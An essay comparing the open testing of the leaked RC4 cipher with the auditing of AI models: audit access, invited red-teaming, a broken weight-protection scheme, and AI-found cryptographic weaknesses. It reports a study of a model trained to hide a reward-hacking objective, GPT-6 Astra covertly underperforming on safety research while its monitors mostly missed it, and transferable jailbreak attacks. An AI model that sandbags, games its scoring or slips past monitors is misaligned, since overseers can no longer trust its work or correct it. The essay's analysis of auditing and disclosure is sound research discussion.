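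A delay of a few months can still benefit public safety. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities. The restriction had given defenders a head start, but this helped only where someone repaired the flaws in time.

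### Rebuilding RC4 and rebuilding a model

Independent rediscovery was never much of a threat to RC4's secrecy. Another cryptographer could have invented an equally good cipher, but was unlikely to hit on the same design by chance. Competitors who wanted a compatible product needed that exact design, because software that differed from RC4 in a single step could not have read RC4 messages. RSA's secret therefore kept most of its commercial value for seven years, until the leak removed much of it within a week.

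An AI company's secrets lose value more gradually than RC4's did, because a competitor's model only has to be about as good. But unlike the leaked RC4 code, even an exact copy of a model's architecture is useless until someone trains it, which takes an enormous amount of computation.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. A leading AI chip from 2022 could perform at most about a quadrillion operations per second. Running constantly at that speed, one chip would have needed 184 years to do the training, and ten thousand would have needed about a week.

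Catching up with a leading model still takes less computation than building it first. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index, almost matching the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many operations as training Kimi K2.5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot may have needed less computation because of better engineering, published research, distillation or a mixture of these. Distillation can supply some of the data, and published research can supply much of the method, but a company training its own model from scratch still has to obtain the chips.

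## Who can test a cipher, and who can test a closed model?

Few organisations can afford to rebuild a leading AI model, but many more people need to know whether existing models are sound. RC4 was easy to check once its code was public. Jenkins found a bias in its output within two days of the sci.crypt post, and he didn't need a grant or RSA's permission to do it.

He had the complete algorithm, so he could run it as often as he liked and build miniature versions of it. He and his readers agreed that a keystream should look random and that any reliable departure from randomness was a flaw, even if people disagreed about how much it mattered. Because the same key always gives the same keystream, anyone who doubted his figures could repeat the experiment. AlFardan and colleagues were still testing the same cipher in 2013.

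### What customers can find out

Customers of a closed model have only black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that most audits of leading models at the time relied on this kind of access, which they thought was too limited. An auditor who tries one input after another may find a failure, but learns little about its cause and cannot rule out other failures.

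Models are hard to test partly because they have so many possible inputs. If a model recognises 100,000 different tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, about 300 billion times the number of 128-bit keys. Nobody has tried every RC4 key either, but nearly all of them behave alike, so a random sample is informative. A model, however, can behave well on almost every prompt and badly on a few that no sample includes.

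Casper and his co-authors wanted auditors to have "white-box" access, which means they can examine a model's weights and internal calculations and retrain it. Retraining sometimes brings out abilities that a model has learned but does not normally display. They also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. The developer can provide all of this without giving away a copy of the weights, because auditors can work through a special interface or on the developer's premises.

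An experiment at Anthropic the following year supports them. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: getting high scores from the scoring programs that developers use in training, including by exploiting their faults. One of these invented faults was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and did not find it.

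The experiment was small, and the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights alone would have helped. The training data was very useful to the successful teams, and outsiders rarely get it even with an open-weight model.

Customers also have trouble repeating each other's tests. A closed model often gives different answers to the same prompt, and its developer can change or withdraw it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. In the first draft of their paper, they reported that the March 2023 version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become much worse.

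Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version called almost any number prime and the June version called almost none prime, so neither could do the task. Narayanan and Kapoor could correct the mistake because both versions were still available. If OpenAI had already withdrawn the March version, the misleading result might have gone uncorrected.

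The dispute also shows how hard it is to agree on what counts as a failure. Everyone accepted the figures, but they disagreed about whether the model had got worse. Safety is harder to define than arithmetic, because a detailed answer about a virus may help a student or a terrorist, and a model that refuses both fails the student. Some people would call a model "broken" if one clever prompt gets past its safeguards, while others would use the word only for a method that works on every dangerous question. People who test AI models have no vocabulary as settled as that of cryptographers, who have separate names for a distinguishing attack and for plaintext recovery.

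A company's terms of service can discourage people from testing its models. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the rules companies use against misuse also deter honest research, because a researcher who probes a model's safeguards looks much like someone who wants to abuse it. Some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. Several companies had programmes for researchers but chose who could join.

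RSA's licence had also forbidden reverse engineering, but once the code was on the internet, RSA had no practical way to stop Jenkins from running it. An AI company can stop a tester in seconds by closing their account.

### What invited testers can see

Governments and a few independent organisations get more access than customers do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the company's work with the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

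CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws harmless. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

By 2026 the American government was also doing much of its testing in secret. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. He wrote that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he likened this to a secret system of regulation. He gave no names or reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether the decisions were sound. He also thought the NSA was the only federal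 agency with the skills and staff for the job.

European officials have a stronger legal position because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Those powers were due to take effect in August 2026. A right to demand access is more useful than an invitation, but only if the Commission has people who know what to look for.

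Invited testers may not be free to publish what they find. METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025. OpenAI gave METR the model's hidden reasoning and some confidential information about training. In return, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition in the report, so readers can take it into account, but they still cannot repeat the test.

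Outsiders could confirm the verdict of Skipjack's invited reviewers once the NSA released the design. AI companies rarely release the weights of old closed models, so outsiders may never be able to check most invited reviews of those models in the same way.

| | RC4 after the leak | Closed model, ordinary customer | Closed model, invited tester | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tester can examine | The whole algorithm | Inputs and outputs | Whatever the developer shows or the law requires | The weights, but seldom the training data |
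| Can others repeat the test later? | Yes | Only while that version is available | Rarely | Yes |
| Who can stop the test? | Nobody, in practice | The developer | The developer or a government | Nobody, in practice |

### A scheme that outsiders could break

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a compromise between open and closed weights. Its scheme, TaylorMLP, lets people run a model on their own computers without seeing all of its original weights. Users would not have to send private data to the developer, who could still avoid giving the model away.

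The scheme uses Taylor series, a standard way of approximating a complicated curve near a chosen point by adding up simple terms. Reduced to a single number, a protected part of the model calculates

y ≈ Θ₀ + Θ₁(z − z₀) + Θ₂(z − z₀)² + … + Θ_N(z − z₀)ᴺ

Here z is the number that enters this part of the model, z₀ is the chosen point, and y is the result. The developer uses the secret weights to work out the coefficients Θ₀ to Θ_N, then publishes the coefficients instead of the weights. Adding more terms makes the result more accurate but slower to calculate.

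Wang and colleagues wanted their scheme to be slow so that people could try a model but would be discouraged from using it on a large scale without permission. They tested the scheme on Llama-3-8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, and protected about 1.3 billion of its 8 billion weights.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Average score on four tests | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 0.031 seconds |
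| Protected, N = 0 | 20.7% | 0.036 seconds |
| Protected, N = 2 | 43.4% | 0.068 seconds |
| Protected, N = 4 | 44.0% | 0.134 seconds |
| Protected, N = 8 | 44.1% | 0.324 seconds |

With N = 4, the protected model was as accurate as the original and took about four times as long. Wang and colleagues also claimed that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from the coefficients. As evidence, they tried to restore the missing weights of another model, Mistral-7B, by training on the test subjects. The retrained model averaged 7.8%, compared with 46.1% for the original. The experiment tested only one recovery method, so it did not show that every method would fail.

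A year later, outsiders recovered the weights. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that TaylorMLP's security rested on informal assumptions. They first defined what it would mean for such a scheme to fail, writing each definition as a game between a developer and an attacker, as cryptographers do.

In the simplest game, the attacker receives the protected version and tries to produce the original weights, winning if the guess is close enough by a measure fixed in advance. The scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible chance of winning. Yang and colleagues consider this a low standard, since an attacker could do damage without recovering the exact weights. But TaylorMLP failed even this test, so it is plainly insecure.

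In another game, the attacker tries to get the model's answers with less computation than the official slow method requires. A scheme that passes this test also passes the first one, provided that recovering the weights takes little computation compared with the delay, because anyone who recovered them could run the original model at full speed.

The last game closely resembles a distinguishing attack on a cipher. The attacker sees two sets of original weights and one protected version, and has to decide which set it came from. A coin toss would be right half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

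2 × |probability of a correct answer − ½|

The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for an attacker who is always right. Yang and colleagues adapted this game from a definition of secure encryption that Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published in 1984. An attacker can win the game without recovering any weights, just as Jenkins could recognise RC4's output without recovering a key.

TaylorMLP was about as easy to test as the leaked RC4 code. Wang and colleagues had published their source code and made a precise claim. They had also used models whose original weights were public, so anyone who thought they had recovered the weights could compare them with the originals. The failure did little harm because it came before any major company had relied on the scheme to protect a valuable model. A company that had kept its protection method secret might have learned of the weakness only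 after a theft.

### A flaw that OpenAI found itself

OpenAI's own staff found a more troubling flaw. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (4 November 2026), the company reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had noticed the model abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles.

OpenAI then gave Astra matched programming tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was described as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

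The drop came with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. A researcher can respond to a refusal by explaining the purpose or doing the work another way, but poor work that looks like an honest effort may lead the researcher to abandon a good idea. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

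A customer such as a university group could probably afford the measurement itself. By a standard calculation, about 490 graded items in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 16%, if the items were independent. Items from the same task are not fully independent, so a real test would need more.

The customer would first have needed a reason to look. A model that fails 84% of the time on ordinary research and 90% on safety research seems bad at research in general. OpenAI's staff used Astra every day on work they understood well, so they had a better chance of noticing something odd. They could also compare versions from different stages of training, and found that the gap between the two failure rates grew during reinforcement learning. A customer sees only the finished model and, usually, a summary of its reasoning.

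OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an embarrassing result. But the public learned of it because the company decided to tell them, and other developers may have found similar flaws and said nothing.

### What happens after someone finds a flaw?

People can replace a cipher once they know it is weak. Replacing it may take years, as it did with RC4 in TLS, and cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Still, engineers usually have a better cipher available and can check whether a product uses it.

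AI companies can fix some flaws just as definitely. The holes in ChatGPT Agent were partly ordinary software faults, and OpenAI closed them in a day. Learned behaviour is harder to correct. OpenAI did not find the exact cause of Astra's underperformance, so it cannot easily be sure that its next model won't have the same problem. Retraining might remove the gap on the tasks OpenAI measured but leave it on others.

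How openly people should discuss flaws depends partly on how hard the flaws are to fix. In *Biosecurity Culture, Computer Security Culture* (2023), Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who moved into work on preventing pandemics, compared the customs of the two fields. Computer security experts admire people who break things, and they expect a full public account once the manufacturer has had a few months to respond. Kaufman thought this openness had served computing very well, but he supported much more caution in biosecurity, both in looking for weaknesses and in publishing them.

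His explanation was that a software company can issue a fix, users can protect themselves in the meantime, and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. The human body has no manufacturer to issue a fix, a vaccine against one threat may take years, and a general defence may be impossible.

The same point about repair underlies Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI, though Kaufman was not writing about AI. The comparison fits some flaws better than others. If a tester finds a prompt that gets past a closed model's safeguards, the developer can respond for every user at once, so the computer security custom of warning privately and then publishing works well. But if the tester finds that a model can explain how to make a dangerous virus, publishing the explanation would do harm that no software update could undo. The tester can still report publicly that the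 model failed and leave out the explanation.

Open-weight models are a harder case because nobody can update all the copies. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove their built-in safeguards. But open weights also let researchers look inside a model, retrain it and keep the same version for years, which restores much of what made RC4 testable.

Research on open models can also reveal problems in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to find text that defeated refusal training. The same text often worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though very rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. They told the companies before publishing. Their result was a valuable warning about a whole method of training, and showed that attackers could use open models to prepare attacks on closed ones.

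If a model could not help much with a serious attack, the research made possible by releasing its weights is probably worth more than the lost safeguards. For a more dangerous model, the developer can provide much of the same benefit by letting researchers work with the weights on its own machines, as Casper and colleagues proposed, and can end the arrangement if it goes badly.

But studying open models cannot fully replace studying closed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from the same company, and only Astra had the large gap. A researcher who studied an open-weight model from a different company would have had no reason to expect that gap.

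### Private tests of public ciphers

Most ciphers in wide use today are public, so anyone can still study them as Jenkins studied RC4. But in late 2026, some of the strongest analysis came from AI models that the public could not use.

Anthropic published one such analysis on 30 November. Its unreleased models had found a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which hides information in many-dimensional grids of points. Several American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, use lattices with a regular structure. Anthropic had sent the results two weeks before publication to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new group of independent cryptographers.

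CIRG responded on the day of publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a quantum computer would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards.

The result matters because, if designers made each structured part of the cipher larger, the work of attacking it would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. The current standards increase security by adding more parts of a fixed size, so the result does not directly lead to a practical attack. CIRG expected others to improve the method but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It advised people to continue adopting the standards at the highest security level each application can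 support.

Public testing worked much as it had in 1994, except that an AI model made the discovery. Cryptographers could read the mathematics, estimate the computing resources an attack would need, and disagree with Anthropic.

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, issued a joint warning that the public could not check. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

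Sabin (2026) pointed out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. In its technical guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several common methods it had never approved for such networks, but it did not say that anyone had weakened them. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

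Outsiders could only guess how serious the threat was. Experts interviewed in Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but advised businesses to upgrade quickly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, reported that even specialists struggled to judge the threat because of the mixed messages. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell by more than 20%.

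Three days after the warning, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They do not affect the American post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies have restricted access to the findings and do not plan to publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses.

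They said they had looked because a developer should know what a model can do before releasing it, and because early discovery gives defenders time to act. They also cited Goldwasser, whose 1984 definition Yang and colleagues adapted. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argued that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

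The government seems to disagree, at least in part. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because it feared China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all three did. An early December Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, cites two unnamed people who said all three had paused at the NSA's request.

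The dates are uncertain. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said that Google had nearly stopped in November. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, repeats those months but also places the NSA's order in the week of the public warning, which cannot be right if the order is why the companies stopped. Anthropic shared its lattice results in mid-November, so if it had paused by then, it must have already finished that work or been given an exception.

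According to Reuters, the NSA is considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see any important finding first, and companies would have to limit what customers can learn about weaknesses in ciphers. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the government was right to make these decisions because of its strong interest in encryption.

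The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s, which limited exported RC4 to a 40-bit key. Critics doubt the new rules would work any better. The companies employ researchers from many countries, so a clearance requirement could bar people from continuing research they had started. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". He also distrusted the NSA to guard such discoveries, because it both protects American communications and breaks into other people's.

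That conflict of interest is real, and keeping the findings secret makes it worse. If only one agency knew of a weakness, it could delay a repair to keep exploiting the weakness, and outsiders couldn't tell. In this case the NSA did warn the public, and faster than the companies expected, according to VandeHei. People can follow its advice without knowing what is wrong because the new standards rely on different mathematics.

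There is still a good argument for withholding the details. Publishing RC4's flaws in 1995 gave attackers little they could use, but a method that might break encryption in worldwide use could help a well-funded attacker long before everyone had upgraded. Midnight Blue also kept its findings about the police radios secret for a time after a private warning, though it gave a date by which it would publish, which Anthropic and OpenAI have not done.

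CIRG had asked AI companies to report not only their successes but also what they had tried, which ciphers had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. People trust a cipher more after capable attackers have failed to break it. Without such reports, the public cannot tell whether a model spent a month trying to break a particular cipher or never tried. Companies could probably publish many of these negative results without helping an attacker, although a list of the ciphers that survived would hint at which ones had not.

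Independent cryptographers may also find it harder to do the work themselves, because Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common ciphers. Honest research on a cipher's weaknesses is hard to tell from an attempt to exploit them, as Hugging Face found when Claude's safeguards hindered its investigation of a break-in.

Such restrictions may not last long. If open-weight models stay only months behind closed ones, models with similar code-breaking ability could be free to download during 2027, although an attack might still need more computing power than most people can afford. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026, before the companies' discoveries became public, gives federal agencies until 2030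 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest.
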